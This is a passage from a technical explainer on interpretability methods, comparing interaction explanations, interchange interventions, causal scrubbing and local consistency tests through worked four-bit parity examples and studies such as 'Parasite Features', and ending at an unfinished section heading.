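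For the input 1111 with a baseline of 0, masking a bit turns it from 1 to 0, so the 16 masked states are the 16 possible inputs. An interaction explanation normally covers only masked copies of one input. This is the best case for it, because a formula that fits every masked state matches the function on every possible input.

The weight of an AND interaction depends only on how many bits it contains.

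| Bits in the term | Number of terms | Weight of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 − 2·0 + 1 = 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 − 3·1 + 3·0 − 1 = −4 | −16 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 − 4·0 + 6·1 − 4·0 + 1 = 8 | 8 |

The totals add up to 1, the right output for 1111. For 1011, only the terms without bit 2 count, and they give 1 − 3 + 6 − 4 = 0, which is also right.

All 16 weights are non-zero, so the AND explanation has as many terms as there are outputs to explain. Allowing OR terms helps a little. If the fit must be exact, the weights with the smallest absolute total are:

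- a constant of 1
- −4 for the OR of all four bits
- 4 for the AND of all four bits
- 1 for the OR of each set of three bits
- −1 for the AND of each set of three bits

That makes 11 terms for 16 outputs, which is still not sparse. We can't drop the weaker terms either, because keeping only the two strongest and refitting the constant gives an R² of −5, far worse than always guessing the average. Any formula without a four-bit term has an R² of 0 at best, because the function is uncorrelated with anything that depends on three bits or fewer.

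The average output for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 unmasked bits is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. This violates the monotonicity condition, so the sparsity theorem doesn't apply. But a violation doesn't prove that the interactions are dense. When Ren and colleagues tested three language models, 10% to 15% of sentences violated monotonicity, yet these sentences still averaged only about 43 to 80 salient interactions out of 1,024. We have calculated the weights for the four-bit function, so we know that its AND and OR explanation isn't sparse.

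Ren and colleagues give parity (whether a count is odd or even) as an example where interactions may not be sparse. They trained a network to judge the parity of ten-bit sequences and measured the exponent p, which describes how sharply masking reduces the network's average output. They found values of p between 9.9 and 19.7, compared with about 0.9 to 1.5 in the language models. With p = 9.9, masking half the input can reduce the average output to a thousandth of what it was. They consider parity an unusual task because it contains "no inference patterns for classification". That seems too strong for our network, which has a simple internal pattern of two comparisons followed by a third, although AND and OR terms describe that pattern badly.

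One XOR term and a constant are enough to describe the outputs. But this short formula treats all four bits alike, so it reveals no more about the pairing than the long one does.

The number of terms also depends on the input. For 0000, masking changes nothing, so the whole explanation is the constant 1. An input with k ones has 2ᵏ non-zero AND terms, although the network does the same comparisons for every input.

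### A second network with the same interactions

A second network compares bits 1 and 3 in a unit U₁₃, compares bits 2 and 4 in a unit U₂₄, and checks whether the two results agree. We will call this the crossed network and the original the neighbour network. Both give the same output for each of the 16 inputs. If the baseline is 0 or 1, interaction weights are calculated from these outputs alone, so the two networks have the same weights for every input.

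No masking experiment that replaces bits with 0 or 1 can show which of the two networks we have. A baseline of 0.5 can, but it gives them values that no real input contains. For the input 1100 with bits 2 and 4 masked, both networks receive 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, but the neighbour network outputs 1 and the crossed network outputs 0.

### Swapping the result of one comparison

Each pairing is also a hypothesis about the neighbour network, and we can use interchange interventions to distinguish the two. The neighbour hypothesis has the variables M₁₂ (bits 1 and 2 match) and M₃₄ (bits 3 and 4 match), aligned with U₁₂ and U₃₄. The rival hypothesis has M₁₃ and M₂₄. Suppose we align M₁₃ with U₁₂.

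Take 1111 as the base input and 1011 as the source input, and copy U₁₂ from the source run into the base run.

| | Value from the source | Value from the base | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour network | U₁₂ = 0 | U₃₄ = 1 | 0 |
| Neighbour hypothesis | M₁₂ = 0 | M₃₄ = 1 | 0 |
| Rival hypothesis | M₁₃ = 1 | M₂₄ = 1 | 1 |

In 1011, bits 1 and 2 differ but bits 1 and 3 match. The rival hypothesis therefore predicts that the output stays at 1 after the swap, but the network's actual output drops to 0.

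There are 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of base and source. After a swap, the network's output depends on whether the source's bits 1 and 2 and the base's bits 3 and 4 together contain an even number of 1s. The rival's prediction depends in the same way on the source's bits 1 and 3 and the base's bits 2 and 4. The two agree when bits 2 and 3 are equal to each other in both inputs or in neither, which happens in 8 × 8 + 8 × 8 = 128 cases. The rival's IIA with uniform base and source inputs is therefore 128/256 = 0.5. The neighbour hypothesis predicts the output correctly in all 256 cases, so its IIA is 1.0.

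The rival would also score 0.5 if we aligned M₁₃ with a unit that had no effect on the output, so its score is not evidence for it. Changing coordinates with a more flexible alignment map can't help, because U₁₂ and U₃₄ together contain no information about M₁₃. Each combination of their values occurs on four inputs, and bits 1 and 3 match in exactly two of them.

The alignment also fails the exact condition before we swap anything, because U₁₂ is 1 for both 1111 and 1100, while M₁₃ is 1 for 1111 and 0 for 1100. We can still calculate an IIA because we get M₁₃ by running the high-level model on the source input, without translating it from U₁₂.

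### Where an interaction arises

Masking is more informative if we also hold a hidden unit fixed. In both networks, the AND interaction between bits 1 and 2 has a weight of 2. In the neighbour network, setting U₁₂ to 1 reduces the output to U₃₄, whose only AND terms are a constant of 1, −1 for bit 3, −1 for bit 4 and 2 for bits 3 and 4 together. The interaction between bits 1 and 2 therefore disappears. If we set U₃₄ to 1 instead, that interaction keeps its weight of 2, so it arises entirely in U₁₂.

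In the crossed network, the same interaction disappears when we fix either unit. U₁₃ receives bit 1 and U₂₄ receives bit 2, so the network combines the two bits only in the final comparison.

Zhang and colleagues claim that the entire network encodes an interaction. This is true of the four-bit term, which vanishes in both networks when we fix either hidden unit. It is false of the interaction between bits 1 and 2 in the neighbour network. So whether an interaction has a particular location depends on the network, and we can't tell from the interaction weights alone.

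### Why one successful variable is not enough

A high IIA can also be misleading if we test only part of an algorithm. For example, a running-tally algorithm checks whether bits 1 and 2 match, uses bit 3 to update this to whether the first three bits contain an even number of 1s, and then uses bit 4 to get the answer. The first two steps produce its intermediate variables, M₁₂ and T₁₂₃, and the algorithm is correct for every input.

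Aligning M₁₂ with U₁₂ gives an IIA of 1.0. After the swap, the tally combines the source's first two bits with the base's last two, so it always predicts the network's output. But aligning T₁₂₃ with U₃₄ gives an IIA of 0.5, and no alignment map on the two hidden units does better. The network therefore doesn't keep a running tally, which a test of M₁₂ alone would not have shown.

Testing every variable rules out the tally here, but larger hidden layers make it easier for competing algorithms to pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained on the XOR of two bits. Two incompatible algorithms both had perfect IIA on that network.

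### The same hypotheses as circuits

The claim that U₁₂ and U₃₄ are sufficient for the behaviour is trivially true, because the network has no other hidden units to switch off. It also fits both pairings, since it doesn't specify what the units compute.

A circuit made of connections is more specific. The neighbour circuit includes the connections from bits 1 and 2 to U₁₂ and from bits 3 and 4 to U₃₄. Cutting every other connection changes nothing, so its output is right every time. Suppose the rival circuit sends bits 1 and 3 to U₁₂ and bits 2 and 4 to U₃₄. To test it, we must cut the connections from bit 2 to U₁₂ and from bit 3 to U₃₄. When we do this by replacing what they carry with values from a random input, the output is right only half the time. A sufficiency test can therefore expose the wrong pairing, but only if the hypothesis specifies the connections.

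### The tests side by side

All the results below are for the neighbour network. "Match" means that the network's output equals the explanation's prediction.

| Explanation | Variables | Interventions tested | Similarity measure | Statistic and result | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND interactions for 1111 | Four bits, each present or masked, and the output | All 16 masked states | Difference between outputs | Largest error: 0 | The formula gives the right output for all 16 inputs. Either pairing could produce it. |
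| Circuit of units: U₁₂ and U₃₄ | Input, switch, output | Switching off all other hidden units (there are none) | Match or no match | Share of matches: 1.0 | The two units are enough. What they compute remains open. |
| Circuit of connections: bits 1 and 2 to U₁₂, bits 3 and 4 to U₃₄ | Input, switch, output | Replacing what all other connections from the input carry | Match or no match | Share of matches: 1.0 | Each unit needs only its own two bits. What it does with them remains open. |
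| Neighbour hypothesis | M₁₂, M₃₄, the four bits and the output | 256 swaps for each intermediate variable, 4,096 for both at once | Match or no match | Mean (IIA): 1.0 | The units play the roles of M₁₂ and M₃₄ in every state that these swaps produce. |
| Rival hypothesis, M₁₃ aligned with U₁₂ | M₁₃, M₂₄, the four bits and the output | 256 swaps for M₁₃ | Match or no match | Mean (IIA): 0.5, a failure | A pass would have shown that U₁₂ acts as M₁₃ in these swaps. |
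| Running tally | M₁₂, T₁₂₃, the four bits and the output | 256 swaps for each intermediate variable | Match or no match | Mean (IIA): 1.0 for M₁₂, 0.5 for T₁₂₃ | The pass for M₁₂ supports that step only. The algorithm as a whole fails. |

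## How causal scrubbing differs, and when the two tests disagree

Interchange interventions change a high-level variable and check whether the network responds as predicted. Causal scrubbing keeps every high-level variable at its original value, replaces whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant, and checks whether the network still performs as well. Barez and colleagues name these as two popular ways to check that a circuit causes a behaviour. The two tests often agree, but each accepts some explanations that the other rejects.

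### How scrubbing works

*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced the method. In this method, a hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a smaller graph of high-level variables, and a list of which unit corresponds to which variable. It doesn't specify how to translate activations into values. But if one variable depends on another, the network must have a connection between the corresponding units. This requirement alone rules out the running tally from the four-bit example, because T₁₂₃ depends on M₁₂ and the network has no connection from U₁₂ to U₃₄.

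The test works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a base input at random.
2. List the units that feed into the output.
3. For each listed unit that has a high-level variable, draw a new input on which the variable has the same value as on the base input.
4. For the listed units that the explanation leaves out, draw one input completely at random and use their activations on it.
5. Treat each input from step 3 as the base input for its unit, and repeat the procedure for whatever feeds into that unit, until every route reaches the network's input.
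6. Compute the output from all these values. Repeat with new base inputs and average the results.

In the base input 1011, bits 1 and 2 differ, so under the neighbour network's correct explanation, U₁₂ can take its value from any input where they differ, such as 0110. Bits 3 and 4 match, so U₃₄ can take its value from any input where they match, such as 0100. After these swaps, U₁₂ is still 0 and U₃₄ is still 1, so the output is still 0. The output also stays unchanged for every other base input and every permitted swap.

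The average doesn't have to be of the output itself. Chan and colleagues usually include the correct answer and a loss function in the computation, and then report the share of performance recovered:

(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_network),

where L_network is the intact network's loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after scrubbing, and L_random is the loss after shuffling its outputs among the inputs. A value of 100% means that scrubbing did no harm on average.

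*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says that causal scrubbing performs fewer interventions than other methods because it restricts them. Scrubbing does permit fewer kinds of swap, but a single run makes all the permitted swaps at once, throughout the network.

### Copying shared units into a tree

If a unit feeds into several others, scrubbing can send each of them the unit's value on a different input. This effectively turns the network into a tree, with a separate copy of the unit for each path to the output. The difference matters in the following variation on the network we used for path patching, where the input X is 0 or 1.

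- H = X
- K = H
- R = H + 2K
- Y = 1 if H = 1 and R = 2, and 0 otherwise

On real inputs, R is 0 or 3, so Y is always 0. Suppose someone proposes that the output is always 0 and that H, K and R carry no information that matters. Scrubbing may then draw any input for any of them. H reaches Y by three routes: directly, through R, and through K and then R. If the copies of H on these routes are 1, 0 and 1 respectively, then R = 0 + 2 = 2 and Y = 1. This happens one time in eight, so the average output rises from 0 to 0.125 and scrubbing rejects the explanation.

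The explanation passes ordinary interchange interventions, even those that swap several units at once. R can be 2 only if H is 0 and K is 1, but then Y also receives H = 0 and outputs 0. Only a nested intervention, such as a path patch, could give R one value of H and Y another. Which verdict is better depends on the purpose of the explanation. The network never outputs 1 in normal use, so the explanation describes its behaviour correctly, but it leaves out a rule that is present in the network.

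The tree can require a lot of computation. If each layer of an explanation has two variables and each variable depends on both variables in the layer below, the number of routes doubles with every layer, reaching about a million after twenty layers. An interchange intervention needs only one more run for each source input. The number of possible combinations of swaps also grows exponentially, but researchers can test a sample of them.

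### Results with scrubbing

Chan and colleagues first applied scrubbing to a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. They made three claims:

1. Three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has as many open as closed ones. The third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.
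2. The first two heads get their information from the string's first position, where an earlier head has written the overall proportion of open parentheses.
3. The third head reads every position, and what matters at each one is whether the depth there is negative.

The first and second claims together recovered 88% of performance, the first and third 84%, and all three 72%. More specific claims allow more swaps, so an error has more chances to show up. The full hypothesis combined values from up to 51 inputs in one run.

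The 72% figure is less impressive than it looks. The intact network's loss was 0.0003, the shuffled loss was 4.30, and the scrubbed loss was 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of only 0.57. The shuffled loss is so high because the network is very confident, and confident wrong answers add a lot to the loss. The result looks slightly better by accuracy, since the scrubbed network was right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time.

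Scrubbing was more useful for improving a hypothesis. Chan and colleagues also studied induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by predicting B after "A B … A". The standard account of these heads recovered only 35% of performance in a two-layer language model. The figure rose to 86% after they revised the hypothesis to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and to include more routes for information.

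One of the authors later commented on the post that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret such numbers. In another comment, co-author Buck Shlegeris says the results helped convince the team to stop working on interpretability. He thinks few others took up the method because it is annoying to implement, makes explanations look bad, and measures something the field wasn't very focused on.

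Some researchers have since used causal scrubbing, mostly on small models. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a six-layer transformer to find the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a given leaf. They proposed that the network starts at the leaf and climbs one edge per layer. For example, the head in layer 4 would output the node three edges above the leaf. To test this, they replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node in that position. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. On longer paths, the same swaps in the last two layers led to confident wrong answers, so those heads must do something else there.

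Brinkmann and colleagues write that recovering most of the loss shows that an activation corresponds to a specific high-level variable. That claim is too strong for a test of one head at a time, because a head with no effect on the output would also recover 100%. The swaps show that the head passes on no relevant information other than the node. Showing that it does pass on the node would require swapping in a different node and predicting the new answer.

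They also set the zero point differently, at the loss of a model that gives every answer the same probability, which is 0.69 for two possible answers. With that zero point, the 72% for the parentheses would be about −76%, so percentages from different scrubbing studies may not be comparable.

Most circuit research uses a simpler test related to causal scrubbing. Miller and colleagues explain that if a hypothesis specifies only which connections matter, not what the units compute, scrubbing reduces to testing a circuit's edges with resampled values. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) treats this as a special case that needs only two inputs per test. In GPT-2 Small, a hypothesis with 8 of the 144 heads recovered 98.0% of the loss.

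### Explanations that only scrubbing accepts

Scrubbing can't detect when an explanation includes too much. Suppose someone claims that U₁₂ and U₃₄ in the neighbour network each carry all four bits, and that the output depends on the copy in U₁₂. No other input matches the base input on all four bits, so there is nothing to swap and the explanation scores 100%. The same claim would score 100% for any network. It fails under interchange interventions. If we copy U₁₂ from another run, the explanation predicts that run's output, but the network still combines U₁₂ with the base input's bits 3 and 4, so the prediction is right only half the time.

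A milder form of this problem affects variables with many possible values. Chan and colleagues point out that scrubbing does not swap two inputs whose values are only approximately equal. If a variable is continuous, every input may have a different value, and then even a wrong explanation is barely tested. They tried a more general version that makes some swaps more likely than others, but it still had conceptual problems.

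Errors can also cancel, because scrubbing compares averages. This happens with the rival pairing from the four-bit example, which aligns U₁₂ with bits 1 and 3 and U₃₄ with bits 2 and 4. For the base input 1111, scrubbing can take U₁₂ from 1011, where bits 1 and 3 match but U₁₂ is 0. Because bit 2 is free to vary, U₁₂ is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the base input is. The same is true of U₃₄ because bit 3 is free to vary. The output is then also 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its average is 0.5, the same as the intact network's. The rival pairing therefore passes a comparison of average outputs.

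If we average correctness instead, the score falls from 100% to 50%, so 0% of performance is recovered. The loss, which Chan and colleagues usually use, would also expose the rival.

But measuring the loss doesn't always expose a false hypothesis. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) describes a model that should compute the XOR of two bits but always returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. Under the false hypothesis that the model returns the second bit, scrubbing can randomise the first. The scrubbed model is still wrong half the time, although on different inputs, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

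In a second example, the model adds up a list of numbers, and its total is always 2 too high. A false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last number, which is −1 or 1. When scrubbing replaces this number with one from another list, the error falls to 0 a quarter of the time, rises to 4 a quarter of the time, and otherwise stays at 2. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis again recovers 100%. IIA compares the outputs case by case, so it would be 0.5 in the XOR example and 0 for the list. The post recommends looking at the loss on individual samples, which the Redwood team had also started to do.

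A comment on the post makes a reasonable argument for averages. If a network's errors are partly random noise, an explanation has to reproduce that noise to match the network on every input. Someone who wants to know why the network performs well may not need that. This is a good reason not to require a match on every input, but it doesn't make the average a safe measure by itself.

### Explanations that only interchange interventions accept

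In causal scrubbing, unlike in causal abstraction, leaving a unit out of an explanation is a claim that its information doesn't matter. Suppose someone correctly says that U₁₂ in the neighbour network shows whether bits 1 and 2 match, and that the output compares this with bits 3 and 4, but doesn't mention U₃₄. Swaps of U₁₂ give an IIA of 1, but scrubbing would replace U₃₄ with a random value, and accuracy would fall to 50%. To get a fair result from scrubbing, the person explaining the network first has to redraw its graph so that U₃₄ becomes part of the output's rule. Chan and colleagues allow this, but the person has to realise that it's needed.

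Interchange interventions are also too lenient if they swap only one variable at a time, as in some early studies. Suppose a network receives 1, 7 or 18 with equal probability and has five identical units. Each unit outputs 1 if the number is between 5 and 10, and the network goes with the majority. A false explanation gives the units different roles:

- Two units check whether the number is at least 5.
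- Two units check whether it is at most 10.
- One unit checks both.
- The answer is yes if at least four of the five checks succeed.

If we swap a single unit, the other four still agree and outvote it, so the network's answer stays the same. The explanation's answer also stays the same, because the other four checks all succeed for 7, and at least two of them fail for 1 and 18. The explanation therefore has an IIA of 1 on single swaps.

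Scrubbing swaps all the units' values at once. For input 1, the first two units, which supposedly check "at least 5", can only take their values from 1, and the unit that checks both can only take its value from 1 or 18. All three output 0, so the answer is still no. The same reasoning applies to 18. For 7, the first two units take their values from 7 or 18, and the next two from 1 or 7, so each of these four outputs 1 with probability 1/2. The fifth always outputs 1, so a majority needs at least two of the other four, which happens in 11 of 16 cases. The average output is (0 + 11/16 + 0)/3 = 11/48, or about 0.23, compared with 1/3 for the intact network.

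Swapping two units at once also exposes the error. If the base input is 7 and we copy the first two units from a run on 1, the explanation predicts no because only three checks succeed, but the network still outputs yes by three votes to two. Current versions of interchange interventions allow such swaps, so the two tests disagree here only if researchers don't use them.

### Invented mechanisms and a third test

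Both tests measure only the final output, so neither can detect an invented mechanism that doesn't affect it. Suppose the neighbour network has an extra unit W that stores bit 1 and feeds into the output with a weight of zero. Someone adds to the correct explanation that W checks whether bits 1 and 4 match, and that the result has no effect on the output. Swapping W changes neither the network's output nor the explanation's, so IIA is 1 and scrubbing recovers 100%. The claim fails the exact condition for causal abstraction, because W is 1 for both 1111 and 1110 although bits 1 and 4 match only in 1111.

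Locally consistent abstractions offer a third test, which checks intermediate variables but only one step at a time. For each variable, it compares two ways to get from the values that feed into a unit to the value of the variable. One can apply the network's rule for that unit and translate the result, or translate the incoming values and apply the high-level rule. The two results should be equal:

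τ(network rule(incoming values)) = high-level rule(τ(incoming values)).

Researchers can learn the translation τ for the intermediate variables, but they must fix it for the output, because otherwise they could translate every output to the same value and explain nothing. W fails this test because no translation can determine whether bits 1 and 4 match from bit 1 alone.

The test can also accept an incomplete explanation. Suppose a network computes the same value in two units and outputs their average. An explanation that mentions only one unit passes if the incoming values always come from a single real input, because the average then equals the value of either unit. Scrubbing and interchange interventions both reject the explanation, because the unmentioned unit still contributes half of the output.

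| Explanation | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is always 0 and H, K and R don't matter | accept | reject | accept |
| U₁₂ and U₃₄ each carry all four bits | reject | accept | reject |
| The model returns the second bit (it returns the first) | reject | accept on average loss | reject |
| Five identical units have different roles | accept on single swaps, reject on double swaps | reject | reject |
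| W checks whether bits 1 and 4 match | accept | accept | reject |
| Only one of two identical units exists | reject | reject | usually accept |

The tests also differ in how they treat small errors. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and the explanation does the same calculation with slightly less precise numbers. If each step doubles any existing error, a difference of one ten-millionth grows to more than 1 after 24 steps. Interchange interventions and scrubbing let the later steps run, so the explanation would do badly on both. The local test compares one step at a time and finds only 24 tiny errors. It better shows whether the explanation has the right rules, while the other two show whether it can be used to predict the output.

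### What a scrubbing result establishes

Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing uses the high-level model only to choose inputs and never intervenes on it. They therefore describe every scrubbing result with the three-variable model for sufficiency claims, in which scrubbing sets the switch to 1. On this view, passing the test shows only that an algorithm is sufficient for the behaviour, even if the algorithm is detailed.

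This slightly understates what scrubbing can test, because the algorithm still determines which swaps take place. Scrubbing would use different swaps for the two researchers' hypotheses about the same attention heads, which got the same sufficiency score. To test whether the heads copy the unrepeated name, it would take their outputs from sentences with the same unrepeated name. To test whether they copy the first name, it would take them from sentences with the same first name. If the heads copy the unrepeated name, only the second set of swaps would cause errors. The three-variable version also compares outputs one by one, so it would give the rival pairing a score of 0.5 even where a comparison of average outputs passes it.

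Supporters of scrubbing reply that it specifies which interventions to run, whereas researchers using IIA have to choose the distribution of interventions themselves. They also think the tree can express more hypotheses, such as that a head in the first layer matters to only one later head. An ordinary causal model gives a variable the same value for everything that depends on it, so it can't express this hypothesis without splitting the variable. Supporters don't consider the ban on changing high-level values essential, though they say nobody has yet written up a version without it.

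In a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a member of the scrubbing team describes the method as an attempt to compute a hypothesis's most aggressive prediction. The commenter suggests an alternative, searching the permitted swaps for those that make the hypothesis look worst. *Practical Pitfalls* predicts that judging a hypothesis by its single worst experiment would avoid the post's cancellation examples but give less information about how wrong the hypothesis is. This test would still accept the claim that every unit carries the whole input, because that claim permits no swaps.

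## How a wrong explanation can score well

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1 means that no swap contradicted the explanation. A false explanation can reach that score if the alignment map itself performs the computation attributed to the network, if the map connects parts of the network that normally don't interact, or if the swaps never test the part of the explanation that is wrong. Each kind of failure needs its own check, and some popular checks catch only one of them.

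### Alignment maps that are too flexible

In the four-bit example, the rival hypothesis (compare bits 1 and 3, compare bits 2 and 4, then compare the results) had an IIA of only 0.5 on a network that compares neighbouring bits. One extra unit is enough to raise it to 1. Suppose the hidden layer also has a unit S that stores the whole input as a number from 0 to 15, so that S is 11 for 1011 and 15 for 1111. Nothing downstream reads S. We can then build an alignment map as follows:

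1. For each real input n, turn the hidden state into the coordinates (n, n, 0). The first coordinate stands for M₁₃ and the second for M₂₄.
2. Copy the first coordinate from a run on 1011 into a run on 1111. The result is (11, 15, 0), which no real input produces.
3. Because no real input uses these coordinates, we can choose which hidden state they turn back into. The rival predicts an output of 1, so we choose U₁₂ = 1, U₃₄ = 1 and S = 100, and the network outputs 1.
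4. Do the same for the other 239 mixed pairs, with a new value of S for each.

This map is invertible, and the rival passes every single and double swap under it. The intermediate variables are also right, because we can read M₁₃ off the first coordinate and M₂₄ off the second. But the network still compares neighbouring bits. The map is a lookup table of the rival's answers, and the network only turns each entry into an output.

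*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves more generally that any network can match any algorithm if the alignment map can be any invertible function. The proof needs a few assumptions, most of which are visible in the example.

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text, so a table can list them.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states. The original neighbour network violates this, which is why no map could rescue the rival there. The unit S repairs it.
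- Every output has spare hidden states that no real input uses.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task. If base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the map can't correct a wrong answer.

These are weak assumptions for a language model. The last one matters even less in practice, because most tests draw base and source separately and so rarely pair an input with itself. In the paper's experiments, language models with random weights reached an IIA of 100% on the indirect object identification task (the sentences about Mary and John). These models can't do the task, so the score wasn't measuring an algorithm they use to solve it.

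One remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, but these would miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly. Researchers therefore have to choose between a test that may reject true explanations and one that may accept false ones, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complex the maps can be.

Two controls from the section on interchange interventions can help detect when the map, rather than the network, produces the score. The first is to test on new inputs, for which a lookup table has no entries. The second is to test a network with random weights, which shows how much of the score the map can produce alone. Neither control proves that the network carries out the algorithm, because a flexible map could learn the algorithm itself and apply it to new inputs.

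### Parasite features

Linear maps can also mislead, and the problem persists on new inputs. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes maps that join two unrelated directions in a layer. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property, such as the gender of the subject. A steering direction changes the output when a researcher shifts the layer's activations along it, for instance by making a plural verb more likely. A parasite feature is a high-level variable that seems to exist only because the map reads from the first direction and writes to the second.

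One example uses a made-up rule of grammar in which "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" continues with "are". No competent model of English follows this rule. Suppose a model that handles verbs correctly is given one extra neuron, with no outgoing connections, that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The new model behaves exactly like the old one. But if an alignment map uses a direction halfway between the new neuron and the model's direction for verb number, swapping gender along that direction also moves the model towards a different verb.

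For a linear map with one swapped coordinate, the swap has a simple form:

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w.

The read direction r measures how the source differs from the base, and the write direction w determines where that difference goes. The two directions are the same in a rotation but can differ in a general linear map, as long as r · w = 1.

Some invented numbers show why this freedom matters. Suppose that

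- the gender reading is between 1.1 and 1.3 for feminine subjects and between −1.3 and −1.1 for masculine ones,
- the verb-number reading is −1 for every subject, because all of them are singular,
- the model prefers a plural verb above 0.5 and a singular verb below −0.5.

Suppose the map reads gender and, for each unit of difference in that reading, writes 1 unit of gender and 2 units of verb number. Copying from a woman to a man then raises the verb-number reading by at least 2 × 2.2 = 4.4, from −1 to 3.4 or more, so the model ranks "are" above "is". Copying from one woman to another changes the reading by at most 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the model still ranks "is" above "are".

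Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart and compact enough. If the two directions are at right angles, the number of units written per unit read (the gain) must satisfy

(m + t) / 2d < gain < g / s.

Here m is the largest absolute value of any verb-number reading, t is the threshold for changing the verb, and d is a distance from zero that every gender reading exceeds. g is the smallest distance between a verb-number reading and the threshold, and s is the spread of gender readings within a group. In the example, with d = 1, the gain can be anything from 0.75 to 2.5.

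A rotation can't choose its gain. At 45 degrees, it adds only half the gender difference to the verb-number reading, which takes it from −1 to between 0.1 and 0.3, short of the threshold. The corresponding theorem for rotations therefore requires the gender readings to be further apart (d > m + t, or 1.5 here). (The paper's proof subtracts the steering direction from the discriminative one, which pushes the output the wrong way. Adding them repairs the proof.)

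Both theorems also require the network to already follow the algorithm on ordinary inputs, though their statements omit this condition. Under the made-up rule, copying from one woman to another should give "are", but our example still gives "is". A map can therefore make swaps between genders match the rule without making the rule an exact abstraction of the model. This problem does not arise for a task that the network solves, such as addition.

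### Experiments on grammar and addition

Sutter and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for parasite features, with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Their method rotates the whole layer, applies an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates, and swaps one of them.

The first experiment tested the made-up grammar rule on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The new map was trained on 400 sentence pairs and tested on 50 new ones. Many verbs could continue a sentence, so the experiment did not score accuracy but measured how much the swap raised the probability of the intended kind of verb relative to the original kind, on a logarithmic scale. The new map did well across layers, and better than a rotation.

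In two other models, the best layers gave the following results, which we have converted from logarithms into approximate factors.

| Model | Rotation | Rotation plus linear map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 13 times | 12 times |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8 times | 17 times |

Number agreement, which is a real rule, reached a factor of about 74 in Pythia-1B. A factor of 13 is still large for a rule that doesn't exist, and a plain rotation was enough to produce it in GPT-2 Medium. The paper doesn't establish whether that rotation found a parasite feature, but the result is a good reason not to assume rotations are safe.

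The second experiment is more worrying because researchers really looked for the variable it uses. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one from the ones column. In *MIB*, DAS with rotations found this carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B with an IIA of only 65% in the best layer, although the model gets over 99% of such sums right. Sutter and colleagues trained the more flexible map on 34,400 pairs of sums and tested it on 1,000 others. If the pair is 27 + 64 and 18 + 11, swapping in the carry from the second sum, which has none, should change the model's answer to the first from 91 to 81. The map produced such changes far more successfully than a rotation, and worked best in layer 20.

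Three further checks count against the idea that the carry variable was there all along and rotations were too weak to find it. Someone who saw only this result would probably draw that conclusion.

The first tested whether the same map could shift the answer by any number from 1 to 9, instead of by 10, when the carry changes. No addition algorithm does this, yet accuracy was at least 96.6% for every shift. So the success at 10 is very weak evidence of carrying. The layer contains information about whether there is a carry, and the map can attach it to whatever change in the answer a researcher wants.

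In the second, Sutter and colleagues removed the two-dimensional plane that the map had found and let Llama add as usual. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than chance would suggest, so the plane may have some effect, but it is tiny for a plane that supposedly holds the carry. If all pairs of final digits are equally common, 45% of sums need a carry, and a model that never carried would get them all wrong. Sutter and colleagues note that other components can compensate for a missing one, as the Backup Name Mover Heads do, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the plane doesn't hold the carry.

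The third check maps the plane by moving randomly chosen prompts to points all over it and recording how the output changes. For genuine number agreement, singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs. For the carry and the made-up grammar rule, the inputs differed along one diagonal while the output changed along the other. The natural differences between these inputs therefore ran along the boundary between outputs, and only the swap moved a prompt across it.

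Testing on new inputs would not have exposed these features. In a further experiment, the map learned to control a review's sentiment through its topic, linking entertainment with "positive" and food with "negative", although the adjectives should determine the sentiment. Even when every noun and adjective in the test was new, the swap made the intended sentiment 37 times more likely relative to the other. A parasite feature generalises because both of its directions are real, even though the connection between them is false.

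The weakest part of the account is its definition of a parasite feature, which requires the two directions to be causally independent in the model. Sutter and colleagues define this independence only informally, by two conditions that they consider sufficient in general. One is that the directions concern unrelated facts about the world, as with gender and verb number. The other is that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect the decision made along the steering direction. The grammar example clearly meets the first condition, but a carry and a change of 10 are related, so the case against the carry feature depends on the three checks. That case is good, but it concerns only the variable that this map found, and Llama could still store a carry in a non-linear form.

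### The earlier dispute over subspace illusions

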